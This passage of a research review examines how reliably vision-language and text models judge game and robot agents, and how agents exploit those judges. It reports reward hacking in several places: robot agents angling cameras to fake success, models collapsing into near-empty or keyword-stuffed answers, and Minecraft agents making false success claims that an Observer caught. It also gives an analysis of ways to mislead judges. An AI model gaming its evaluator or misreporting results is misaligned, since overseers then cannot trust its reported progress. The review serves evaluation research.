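DeepMind first tried the loop in ASKA on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. The original agent reached the success threshold on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Scores rose steadily over successive generations until the agent passed the threshold on every task. Its average score eventually exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

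The agent doesn't necessarily play better than those people. Gemini scored both, and only the agent had trained to raise Gemini's scores. A person who stopped to look around on the way to the berries might have scored lower on directedness.

In a second experiment, Gemini also set the tasks, with instructions to focus on skills that help a player advance. ASKA's crafting menu is unlike those in the training games, and the original agent struggled with it until Gemini assigned extra practice. People then tested the resulting agent by giving it step-by-step instructions for progressing through the game's technology tree, the order in which a player unlocks new things to make and build. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

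The shelter is the best evidence that the loop improved the agent's play, because it exists in the game whatever score Gemini gives it. The experiment measures how far the agent got with human guidance, but not how often it succeeds.

DeepMind also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. The agent trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural scenes it had not trained in. A generated world has no engine with a list of objects and positions, so a person or a model has to judge from the images whether the agent has, for example, reached a red mushroom.

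### Missing checks on the judge

Apart from the technology tree, all these gains were measured by the same judge that guided the training. DeepMind does not report how often the calibrated judge agreed with people, how often it marked a failed attempt as a success, or whether such errors became more common over the generations. It also does not report any test for reward hacking. The agent may well have improved as much as its scores did, but the scores would also have risen if it had learned to do things that Gemini overrates.

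DeepMind could easily check this in ASKA, where it already had programs that detect success from on-screen text and had used them to test the original agent. *SIMA 2* gives no results from these programs for the self-improved agent. In Genie 3, the researchers could have asked people to rate attempts from early and late generations and checked whether the human ratings rose along with Gemini's.

Research on robots gives some reason to want these checks. *VLAW* (2026) compared a small VLM's yes-or-no answers about whether a robot had succeeded with human labels for 40 attempts. The VLM answered "yes" too often, but accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false successes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Gemini model made for robotics, which gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer and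 2 out of 5 to one that had succeeded. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate, and a different Gemini model watching a game may do better or worse.

DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* lists goal verification in long, complex tasks among the agent's weaknesses. The judge comes from the same model family as the agent, although it has the advantage of seeing the finished attempt.

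### Google DeepMind's work in 2026

Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, still describe SIMA 2 as DeepMind's general game-playing agent and give no new results about its judge. They present a research partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one universe. The research starts in an offline copy of the game, and one aim is planning over weeks or months. A score for a single video would be a poor reward for such plans, because a decision's consequences may come long after the video ends.

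In a Minecraft project from October, described in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents controlled their players by writing programs and reading the text these returned, without any video. After 27 hours and 605 deaths, the team defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's usual final goal. The server's log recorded the win, and no judge rewarded the agents.

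A fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the record. One player's program reported a success that had not happened, and the player retracted the claim two minutes later. Another player reported coming back with valuable materials one second after burning to death, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction. Such claims are much easier to check against a complete text record than from video.

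The Observer also looked for specification gaming, such as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation, and reported none, but one episode was debatable. When the dragon got stuck, all four players deliberately jumped into the void so that the game would unload the empty area and reset the dragon. They had been instructed not to exploit flaws in the environment, but Faldor and colleagues point out that human players also jump into the void as a shortcut. Whether the reset exploits a flaw depends on how one reads the rules, so it can't be determined from the server log.

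### Odysseus: a reward from the game's memory

A VLM can also learn to play without any judge. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on Super Mario Land, a Game Boy game in which Mario runs and jumps through levels full of enemies and gaps. The VLM is the policy. At each turn it describes the screen, reasons about what to do and names up to two buttons to press. The reward is the distance that Mario moves forward:

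$$r_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is Mario's horizontal position, which the researchers read from the game's memory. As with the score differences in RingWorld, moving back cancels the reward from moving forward, so Mario gets almost no reward for running back and forth.

This reward is exact but narrow. It ignores coins, although the model is also prompted to collect them when it is safe. It suits a game in which progress nearly always means moving right, but it would be useless for most of SIMA 2's instructions, such as putting out a campfire.

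Before the reinforcement learning, the VLM trained on example responses that GPT-o3, a larger model, had written for about 5,000 frames from walkthrough videos. GPT-o3 never scored the agent's play. The table shows average progress over the five levels used for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Average progress | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 270 | 12% |
| After the examples | 262 | 11% |
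| After reinforcement learning alone | 1,355 | 59% |
| After both | 1,512 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, without game training | 310 | 13% |
| GLM-4.6V, without game training | 513 | 22% |

The examples did not help on their own, but the reinforcement learning worked better after them. The fully trained agent also made 42% more progress on average than the original model on five levels it had not trained on, and 23% more in another game, Super Mario Bros.

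SIMA 2 uses a single score per attempt, and an experiment by Shi and colleagues is relevant to that choice. They compared learning algorithms on one difficult stretch of the first level. A version of GRPO, a common method for training language models, gave every turn in an attempt the same credit, based on the attempt's total reward, and improved the agent only modestly. PPO, an older method, did much better with a critic, a small network that predicts future reward from the current picture. PPO uses these predictions to estimate whether a turn went better than expected. GRPO made no visible progress when it used the reward from each turn, so frequent rewards were not enough without a critic.

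Some of SIMA 2's tasks last only a few seconds, so one score may be enough to learn from. On a longer task, the agent would have to work out which of a hundred or more actions led to the score.

PPO was also more stable when it ignored every turn that went worse than expected, though this may depend on having an exact reward. With a judge's noisy scores, the agent would still learn from bad turns that the judge overrated, but it would ignore the same turns when the judge correctly scored them low, so the errors would be less likely to cancel out.

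## How reliable the judges are on behaviour over time

The judges in the seven cases received anything from a single message to a video of a whole attempt. The length of play a judge receives limits which questions it can answer about behaviour over time.

| Case | What the judge assessed | Time covered | Judgement about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Messages from separate moments | One moment each | A brief event, if the game prints a message about it |
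| Jiminy Cricket | A command | None, because the agent has not acted yet | None |
| MineCLIP | 16 frames | 0.8 seconds | Motion, although recognising the animal is often enough |
| RL-VLM-F | Images from separate moments | One moment each | None |
| VLM-AR3L | Two images, 16 steps apart during play | 0.8 seconds | Whether the view has improved |
| Trackmania | Five frames | 0.25 seconds | Brief contact and direction of motion |
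| SIMA 2 | A video | A whole attempt | Whether the agent finished, and how directly |

No judge in the table had to put several events in order, count them or work out what caused what. Motif's reward falls when a message repeats, but a program counts the repeats. SIMA 2's criterion of directedness comes closest to a judgement of intent. DeepMind also checks that some results last for several seconds, but uses programs that read the screen. Evidence on these abilities has to come from more general tests of video models.

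### Events that fall between frames

Suppose a car touches a wall and the contact is visible for 0.2 seconds. A judge that receives one frame a second sees the contact only if a frame falls within those 0.2 seconds, which happens one time in five. For an event of $d$ seconds and $f$ evenly spaced frames a second, the chance of catching it is

$$P = \min(1,\ d \cdot f)$$

Sampling five frames a second would always catch this contact, but only in one frame, which doesn't show whether the car is bouncing off the wall or scraping along it. Catching it in two frames requires sampling ten frames a second.

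If the misses are random, they reduce the average penalty for every hit by the same proportion. When the judge detects one hit in five, a penalty of 10 averages 2 per hit, and the designer could compensate by raising it to 50. The reward would still be noisy, since an agent that hits the wall three times has a 51% chance of no penalty. The interval between checked frames can also be much longer than a second. Lu and colleagues had their VLM check about one frame for every 7.5 seconds of play. If those frames were evenly spaced, a bug that lasted one second would appear in one 13% of the time.

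*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 1,000 videos, each with a question whose answer depends on a brief event. Of the events timed, 87.7% lasted a second or less. People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%. On the game videos, people scored 66.7% and Seed-2.0-Pro 39.4%. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks the right option in every order in which the options appear.

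The frame rate explains part of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% with one frame a second and 38.3% with five, which was close to the score of Seed-2.0-Pro, which used its provider's own video processing. Gemini did no better at eight frames a second (36.3%) or 16 (36.6%). The actual rate can also be lower than the nominal one, because models that take separate images received at most 128 of them. For a one-minute video, they got about two frames a second even at the highest setting.

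Better sampling would not fix most of the errors. For 300 of the questions, people checked whether the frames given to open models, at eight frames a second, showed enough to answer the question. They did for at least 278 questions per model, but the models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly.

Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that use CLIP to pick frames relevant to the question. Neither consistently improved accuracy, and both missed more events than evenly spaced frames did. A model that chooses which parts of a video to inspect, as Gemini now can, may select better than CLIP, but it also has to find a brief event before it has seen it.

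### One answer for many frames

Giving the judge more frames per question can blur its answer, as Schmid and Frosio found with longer sequences.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose contact with a wall lasts $k$ frames and the judge gives one answer for each block of $n$ frames. A judge that makes no mistakes, and answers yes whenever a block contains any contact, marks on average

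$$n + k - 1$$

frames as contact. For a contact of four frames, blocks of five lead to 8 marked frames, half of them wrong. Blocks of twenty lead to 23 marked frames, 19 of them wrong. The agent then loses reward for the moments before and after the hit, when it may have been steering away. Schmid and Frosio's blocks overlap, so these figures don't apply to their system exactly, but some of the false alarms about barriers may come from this blurring.

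A judge could avoid the problem by watching a long clip and reporting when the event happened. VLMs have done this badly. For *VideoGameQA-Bench*, Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025) inserted glitches such as flickering or vanishing objects into 100 50-second clips and asked models for the first frame with a glitch. GPT-4.1 noticed a glitch in 72 clips but placed it within five seconds of the right moment in only 19. If the margin applies in both directions, picking a random moment in every clip would also succeed about 19 times. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, placed the glitch within five seconds in 36 clips.

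The models did better when they only had to detect whether a video contained a glitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 78.1% of 1,000 videos. The published scores do not include a human baseline for either task.

### Shuffled and reversed video

Researchers test whether a model uses the order of events by shuffling the frames and measuring how far its accuracy falls. In *What Happens When* (2025), two versions of the open model LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine established benchmarks after shuffling. The researchers suspect that the models infer a plausible course of events from isolated frames. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model can follow events in order.

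Newer benchmarks try to prevent this shortcut by asking questions that depend on the order of the frames. When *TimeBlind* (2026) shuffled the frames, GPT-5 answered 49.6% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. This confirms that the questions require the right order, but doesn't measure how well GPT-5 does when the frames are in order.

The effect of shuffling frames depends on the question. On Moment-Video, Qwen3.6-27B judged whether a brief event had occurred about as accurately with shuffled frames (29.6%) as with ordered ones (28.9%), but shuffling reduced its accuracy at counting events from 21.4% to 11.0%. The model therefore makes some use of order when a question needs it, although it counts poorly even with ordered frames.

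*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) goes further, arguing that VLMs treat a video as an unordered bag of frames. On one set of emotion videos, shuffling the frames moved Qwen3-VL's score from 0.551 to 0.554. But a single frame often shows an emotion clearly, so the model may have had little need for their order. Specialised video networks did much worse on the shuffled clips, which could mean that they use the order well or that they fail on any input unlike their training videos.

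Reversed video tests whether a model can tell the direction of a change. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) builds on a study that provides a human baseline, in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips forwards and backwards. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones, so they tended to assume that time was running forwards. Back-and-forth motion was especially hard. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) is closer to a judge's task because its clips need a different description when they run backwards, as when an opening door becomes a closing one.

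Researchers now also use frame order in training. *ORDO* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that rewards a model for giving different answers about a video and the same video reversed. It also cites a controlled study of training with checkable rewards on synthetic clips, in which much of the improvement did not depend on the frames. A model that improves after such training may therefore only have become better at guessing the expected answer from the question's wording.

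### Questions about gameplay

*GameplayQA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,365 multiple-choice questions about videos of nine multiplayer games, including Counter-Strike and Battlefield. People answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, and the best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 71.3%. The table gives accuracy in percent for some question types.

| Question | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of all models |
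|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an action | 80.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| Put events in order | 77.8 | 82.8 | 55.5 |
| Find when an event happened | 76.9 | 65.1 | 42.7 |
| Count how often it happened | 62.5 | 38.7 | 36.5 |
| Identify the intent of an action | 57.1 | 59.5 | 55.8 |

The human scores for single question types probably rest on very few answers, since 57.1% is what four correct answers out of seven would give. So they don't show that Gemini is better than people at ordering events. The weakness at counting is better supported, because the models' scores rest on 75 to 281 questions per type. Not all models share that weakness, since Qwen3 VL 30B, a much smaller open model, counted correctly 65.3% of the time.

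If people often disagree with the official answer to a question about a player's intent, a judge's agreement with that answer is weak evidence that the judge has understood the player. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several answers to such a question may be defensible.

Some of Moment-Video's questions test understanding of cause less directly, by requiring the model to work out what a brief event led to, such as how many objects remain after several have fallen. People answered 83.3% of these correctly, while Seed-2.0-Pro answered 42.4%.

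Shuffling the frames lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on GameplayQA from 62.7% to 54.8%. The loss was about twice as large for questions about time as for questions about what was on the screen. Models also did worse on questions about other characters' actions than on questions about objects, and among game types they did worst on fast shooters. Most models received one frame per second, up to 32 frames, so part of the difficulty with shooters may come from missing frames.

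A search found no results on these video benchmarks for the strongest models of autumn 2026. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey from September, still reports VideoGameQA-Bench scores for models from 2025. The newest model tested on Moment-Video, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, scored 22.6%, but it is a small, fast version, so its score is a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

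### Judging long attempts at a task

SIMA 2's judge has to decide whether a whole attempt succeeded. The most thorough test of this kind of judgement uses office and web software instead of games. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) collected 1,019 attempts by AI agents at tasks in browsers, on phones and on desktop computers, some of them 100 steps long. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The 27 VLMs tested as judges received the text of the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last five screenshots.

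Claude Opus 4.8 did best, agreeing with the human labels 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard attempts, most of which had divided the human labellers, it agreed 69.7% of the time, recognising about 70% of both the successes and the failures. A judge that always answered "failure" would agree about as often on these attempts, because 70% of them had failed, but would miss every success. The benchmark has no separate human score because people set the ground truth.

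In two thirds of the judges' errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as finished. A majority vote of the best three judges scored only about one percentage point higher than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to fail on the same attempts.

The judges were much less reliable at grading how well a successful attempt had gone. Efficiency was graded on three levels, so guessing would score 33% on average across the levels, and the best judge scored 71.4%. The match between actions and instruction was graded on two levels, and the best judge scored 58.7%, not far above the 50% for guessing. SIMA 2's score combines completion with directedness, which resembles efficiency. If Gemini has the same weakness on games, the directedness part of that score is less trustworthy than the completion part.

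Sun and colleagues then removed parts of the input. Without the text, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Cutting the screenshots from five to three changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and raising the number to 16 brought no consistent gain. The judges relied more on the written account of the attempt than on the screenshots. A game agent that outputs key presses leaves no such account, so a judge with only the video may do considerably worse than these figures suggest.

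### What a log records and what it omits

Text logs help a judge because they record the order of events. If one line records that a guard drew his sword and the next that the player attacked, the judge can tell who acted first. To work this out from video, the judge needs a frame of each action and must recognise both actions and keep them in order. A log also makes repeated events easy to count and gives the exact time of a collision that lasts 0.2 seconds.

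But a log contains only what someone decided to record. Taesiri and colleagues knew exactly when their artificial glitches began because the script that inserted them saved the time. Their other videos show real glitches that players filmed, with no record of when each one began. A game that draws a character's arm through a wall has usually not detected the error, so the glitch appears in the video but not in the log.

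Programs that check a task's outcome have a similar limit, because they can reject a valid solution that the programmer did not foresee. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues found that even the best VLM judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checking programs on about a quarter of desktop tasks. The judges weren't necessarily wrong in all of these cases.

### Captions, comparisons and engine signals

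One remedy is to have a VLM list what happens in the video and when, and have a language model judge the list. This requires the descriptions to be accurate. In GameplayQA, Gemini 3 Pro proposed 3,632 short labels for the actions, states and events in the videos. Human reviewers accepted only 26.2% of the labels unchanged, deleted 31.1% and edited the rest. About four in ten of the edits corrected the times. A language model given the original labels would have judged a partly wrong record of events. Motif avoided this problem because its captions came from the game itself.

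*VLM-AR3L* uses pairwise comparison. The program knows which of the two frames came first, so the judge doesn't have to infer the order. The comparison still misses anything that happens between the frames, and it can't be used for counting.

Some methods hide the order of frames from the judge. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames of an attempt and asks a VLM what percentage of the task is complete in each one. Shuffling makes the VLM rely on what each frame shows, because with the frames in order it could just give each one a higher percentage than the last.

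Signals from the game engine are the most accurate remedy where they exist. For Trackmania, Schmid and Frosio wrote a plugin that reads the car's position and speed. They recorded each edge of the track at 1,000 points and worked out where the car was between the nearest two. This work was specific to one game and covers only questions that can be answered from position and speed. A designer who can't use such signals in training could still use them on a sample of the play to measure how often the judge is wrong.

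### Prompts tuned on demonstrations

A designer can also improve the judge's instructions with a few recorded successes. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, did this for robot tasks, where a VLM answers whether an attempt has succeeded. Their method works as follows:

1. People provide three to ten demonstrations and mark when each one succeeds.
2. The system cuts every demonstration off at each of its steps. A demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, most of which end before the task is complete.
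3. The judge labels the clips, using the current instruction.
4. A second VLM receives examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
5. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores better, and repeats the last three steps up to 100 times.

The cut-off clips test whether the judge distinguishes unfinished tasks from finished ones. On the task of putting a can in its place, the judge often reported success while the robot was still picking the can up. It accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all the finished ones. With the tuned instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones.

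Gumbsch and colleagues chose this trade-off on purpose. The score for an instruction is

$$\text{score} = \text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it accepts. The original instruction scores 0.749 and the tuned one 1.007. The reason for the lopsided weights is that early in training almost every attempt fails. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts and the original error rates apply, it receives one deserved reward and about 26 undeserved ones. With the tuned instruction it receives the deserved reward about two thirds of the time and no others. The weights also carry a risk, since an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.000, almost as much as the tuned one. The researchers therefore ran the search several times from different starting points and kept the best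 result.

Agents trained with the tuned instructions outperformed those trained with the original ones on all the simulated tasks shown. Over three training runs on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they did as well as agents trained with a hand-defined success check. GVL, which shuffles frames, solved some of the simulated tasks but performed far below the true reward.

For a game, a designer could record a few wins and tune a judge of completion in the same way. Tuning a judge to count or to assess intent would need different examples and labels. The 0% false alarm rate is optimistic because it comes from the demonstrations used to tune the system. Every unfinished clip in that set also shows an expert on the way to success, so the test contains none of the odd failures that an untrained agent produces.

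## How exploitable the judges are, compared with judges of text

If a judge accepts an untrained agent's odd failure as a success, the agent learns to repeat it. A judge can therefore do well on fixed examples and still give a reward that an agent can exploit.

### The judge, the reward model and the success check

An agent can exploit an error in the judge, in the reward model trained on the judge's labels, or in the environment's own success check. A designer has to know which of them failed, because a better judge won't fix a faulty success check.

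In SIMA 2, the agent can exploit the judge directly, because it benefits from whatever Gemini overrates. In Motif, the agent can exploit only the fixed reward model, including any errors that model copied from Llama 2. In RL-VLM-F, the agent can exploit both the reward model and the judge, because the judge keeps labelling new play. The hallucinated oracle in NetHack came from an error in the environment's check.

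A designer can find the source of an error by taking a high-reward attempt that a person considers a failure and showing it to the judge again. If the judge rejects the attempt, the error is in the reward model. If the judge accepts it but the game engine records a failure, the error is in the judge. If the engine's check also records a success, the check needs repair.

Some methods leave out one of these parts. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) drops the trained reward model and has an unmodified VLM verify success. This leaves one fewer network to exploit, but the agent now trains directly on the judge's mistakes. The paper reports better performance on hard tasks that a robot learns from scratch.

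Flaws in success checks are hard to study because nobody knows in advance where they are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) therefore plants shortcuts in text games, so that a program can record with certainty whether a language model takes one.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the judged reward while the ground truth stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in language models. Because human labels were too expensive, the study used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons. Optimising replies against the smaller models kept raising those models' scores, but the ground-truth score rose at first and later fell.

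One form of optimisation in these experiments needs no training. A language model writes $n$ replies to a prompt, and the reward model picks the reply with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the chosen replies become less typical of the language model. The KL divergence is a standard measure of this distance, and for this method it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the ground-truth score follows

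$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how much the reward model's errors lower it. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best of 10 replies has a true score of 0.90, the best of 1,000 has 1.25, and the best of 60,000 has 1.16. Past the peak, choosing from more replies mostly finds ones that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall.

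Simple random errors in the judged score would not make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality, true quality keeps rising with the judged score, but more slowly. If the errors also vary as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the judged score is real. A fall in true quality therefore indicates another kind of error, such as errors that get worse as the policy moves into unfamiliar situations.

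This measurement is easier in games because the engine can often supply the ground truth, as it did for Schmid and Frosio in Trackmania. A designer can plot the judge's average reward and the engine's success rate on the same chart during training. A constant gap between the curves may be harmless, but a widening gap is a warning. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tracks such a gap for language models that answer questions. It takes the share of answers the judge accepts and subtracts the share that match a hidden answer key, which it never uses for judging or training.

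### When most rewarded attempts are failures

A judge can be right most of the time and still reward mainly failures. Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and 980 fail. The judge rewards 18 of the successes and 49 of the failures, so 49 of the 67 rewarded attempts, or 73%, are failures. In general, if $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $d$ the share of successes that the judge detects and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts, the share of false successes among the rewarded attempts is

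$$\frac{(1-s)\,f}{s\,d + (1-s)\,f}$$

Detecting more of the successes hardly helps here. A judge that accepted all 20 would still give 71% of its rewards to failures. To bring failures' share of the rewards below half, the designer would have to reduce the fraction of failures the judge accepts from 5% to about 1.8%.

The problem shrinks if the agent improves. At a success rate of 50%, only about 5% of the same judge's rewards go to failures. The risk is therefore greatest at the start of training, when the agent still has to discover what success is. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* ranks how vulnerable different settings are by $(1-s)f$, the share of all attempts that earn an undeserved reward, measured before training. In the example, it is 0.049.

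The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If every failure had the same 5% chance of passing, a success would still earn 18 times as much as a failure on average, and the agent could slowly learn from the difference. But the average would also be 5% if one kind of failure, making up a twentieth of all failures, always passed and the rest never did. That kind of failure would earn more on average than a success, because the judge misses one success in ten. If it were also easier to produce, the agent would learn to produce it.

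Training then changes the error rate. If the share of failed attempts that the judge passes grows from 5% to 50% while true success stays at 2%, the judge rewards 508 attempts in 1,000 instead of 67. On a chart of the judged reward alone, this would look like excellent progress.

### Agents that gained reward without success

The most direct evidence from games concerns similarity scores. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure; Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft; and Minigrid, where the agent carries out a series of instructions on a grid. Two judges scored how closely the agent's play matched an expert's written instructions, one using only the current frame and the other using how the scene had changed. Both had been trained on expert play, with labels from the game engine.

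In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to fetch a key and escape. The judge rewarded it throughout the room, even for falling off cliffs. The agent tended to repeat easy actions that earned reward, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected harder ones that needed good timing.

The table shows the scores by type of reward added to the game's own sparse reward. Higher is better.

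| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| For novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Judge of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Judge of changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents with a judge did no better than agents without one in Montezuma's Revenge, and clearly worse in the other games. Exploitation doesn't explain all of this. In Minigrid, the judges often failed to recognise that the agent had reached a goal, probably because the game's abstract shapes look unlike anything in their training data.

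Huang and colleagues used artificial rewards to test two kinds of error separately. One version left out some of the deserved rewards, and the other added small undeserved rewards at some places on the map. The undeserved rewards harmed the agent more than the missing ones did, even though it could collect each of them only once. They acknowledge that using tasks with very sparse rewards may exaggerate this difference, since a reward for partly correct play can sometimes help an agent explore.

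Tests of why the judges accepted failures used mismatched pairs of clips and instructions. Clips were reversed, "do not" was added to instructions, and parts of a sequence were swapped or cut off. The judges still gave these pairs high scores. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could earn reward for picking up the tool alone.

Similarity rewards don't always fail this way. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking in their simulated home or on their emulated phone.

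For VLMs that answer in text, the best-measured cases come from robotics. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut, with an untuned VLM as the only source of reward. Over five training runs, the reward from the VLM rose, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, and the agent learned to produce the scenes that triggered those reports.

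*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) tested several judges on 40 robot tasks, most of them in simulation. The agents started with random actions and received no demonstrations and no reward other than the judge's estimate of progress. Agents succeeded at least half the time on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini. When training with GPT-5 or a Gemini model failed, the judge typically reported high progress although the agent had achieved almost nothing, as measured by the true reward.

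SOLE-R1 is itself a VLM with 8 billion parameters, trained to describe what changes in a robot video and to estimate progress. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, agents succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks. When agents failed, it more often recognised that they were not succeeding, but its reward was too flat or noisy to help them improve.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. The table gives the results in percent.

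| Main error | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER | SOLE-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 42 | 38 | 35 | 9 |
| Gave credit for a scene that resembled the goal | 18 | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 14 | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Could not determine an object's state from the view | 11 | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Other | 15 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

When general-purpose models were the judges, agents learned to position the camera or the objects so that the judge reported success. One of the robot's cameras was on its wrist, so moving the arm changed the view. Schroeder and colleagues were testing their own judge against others, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models, but they were strong general models when the researchers tested them, and ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to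 find their weaknesses.

### Weaknesses of text judges

Text judges can also be exploited. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model in training collapsed into near-empty answers because its judge kept rewarding them. The judge had 72 billion parameters, so the failure is not limited to small models.

An optimiser can also find a weakness without being told about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose judge responded too strongly to certain keywords. The agent's optimisation process learned to imitate the right vocabulary because this was an easier way to score than being precise.

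The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges on a standard set of chat answers and found a length bias of at most 0.010, but warns against generalising from one set of instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three preferred the longer answer, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44, one slightly preferred the shorter answer, and one was nearly neutral. The studies measured bias differently, so their figures are not comparable. Together they suggest that a judge can show little length bias on ordinary answers and still overrate the padded answers that an optimiser may produce.

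Bias from the order of the options has become small in some recent models. In *Reliability without Validity*, it averaged 0.020 for three Anthropic judges and was 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of multimodal answers are still sensitive to order, are even more sensitive to length, and tend to score their own answers higher. This last tendency may matter when one Gemini model judges another, as in SIMA 2, although a video of key presses probably gives the judge fewer signs of who produced it than a written answer does.

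Text judges seem to do better when they reason before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models trained on the verdicts of judges without reasoning showed severe reward hacking. Models trained with reasoning judges also scored better with a larger judge that was not used in training. But the larger judge is also a language model, so it may have the same weaknesses as the smaller ones.

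Reasoning helped SOLE-R1 in a different way. A version trained without it produced a flatter, noisier reward, and the additional failures came mostly from weak reward rather than reward hacking.

### Games and text compared

An agent in a game has several advantages over a chat model in exploiting its judge. One is that it often chooses what the judge sees. In a first-person game, the agent controls the camera, and a judge that receives only the screen can't distinguish something that has disappeared from something that is out of sight.

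Game agents also get many chances to find a judge's errors. ONI's agents trained in NetHack for two billion steps, so a trick that occurs by chance once in a million steps would occur about 2,000 times. A chat model that wrote 200,000 replies in training would have an 82% chance of never coming across a trick that appears in one reply in a million. Many game agents also receive a reward at every step, so they can exploit a small error in the reward repeatedly, as in the endless laps of RingWorld.

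Chat models and game agents also tend to start this kind of training differently. A chat model usually begins with sensible replies, and designers can limit how far it moves away from them. Most of the game agents in these studies began with random actions, and keeping them close to random play would prevent them from learning anything. The limit therefore makes sense only for an agent that has first learned from human play, like SIMA 2.

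In other respects, a judge of text is easier to exploit. A chat model writes the text that the judge reads, so it can pad an answer, add keywords or sound confident. An agent that outputs only key presses cannot use words to persuade its judge, and it has to create any misleading scene within the rules of the game. For example, Motif's judge tended to prefer longer messages, but the agent could only trigger messages that the game already contained.

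This protection weakens when the agent can write text that the judge reads. Sun and colleagues found that the judges they tested on computer use relied heavily on each agent's own account of its actions. A game agent that explains its moves could mislead its judge in the same way.

Cheating is also easier to expose in a game, because a program can check whether a bucket contains milk but not whether an essay is thoughtful. Text tasks with checkable answers share this advantage, as the hidden answer key shows.

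Some research falls between the two cases. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that look at an image and write an answer, and reports that their reward can rise while the quality of their answers falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such models often learn to guess from the wording of the question and ignore the image. A game agent can't use this shortcut if its reward depends on what happens in the game.

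A limited search found no study that trained the same agent on the same task twice, once with a judge that watches the video and once with a judge that reads a log of the same events, though one may still exist. The closest result is from Gran Turismo, where GPT-4.1 judged somewhat better from the recorded data alone than from the video alone, but the agents had not trained against either version of the judge.

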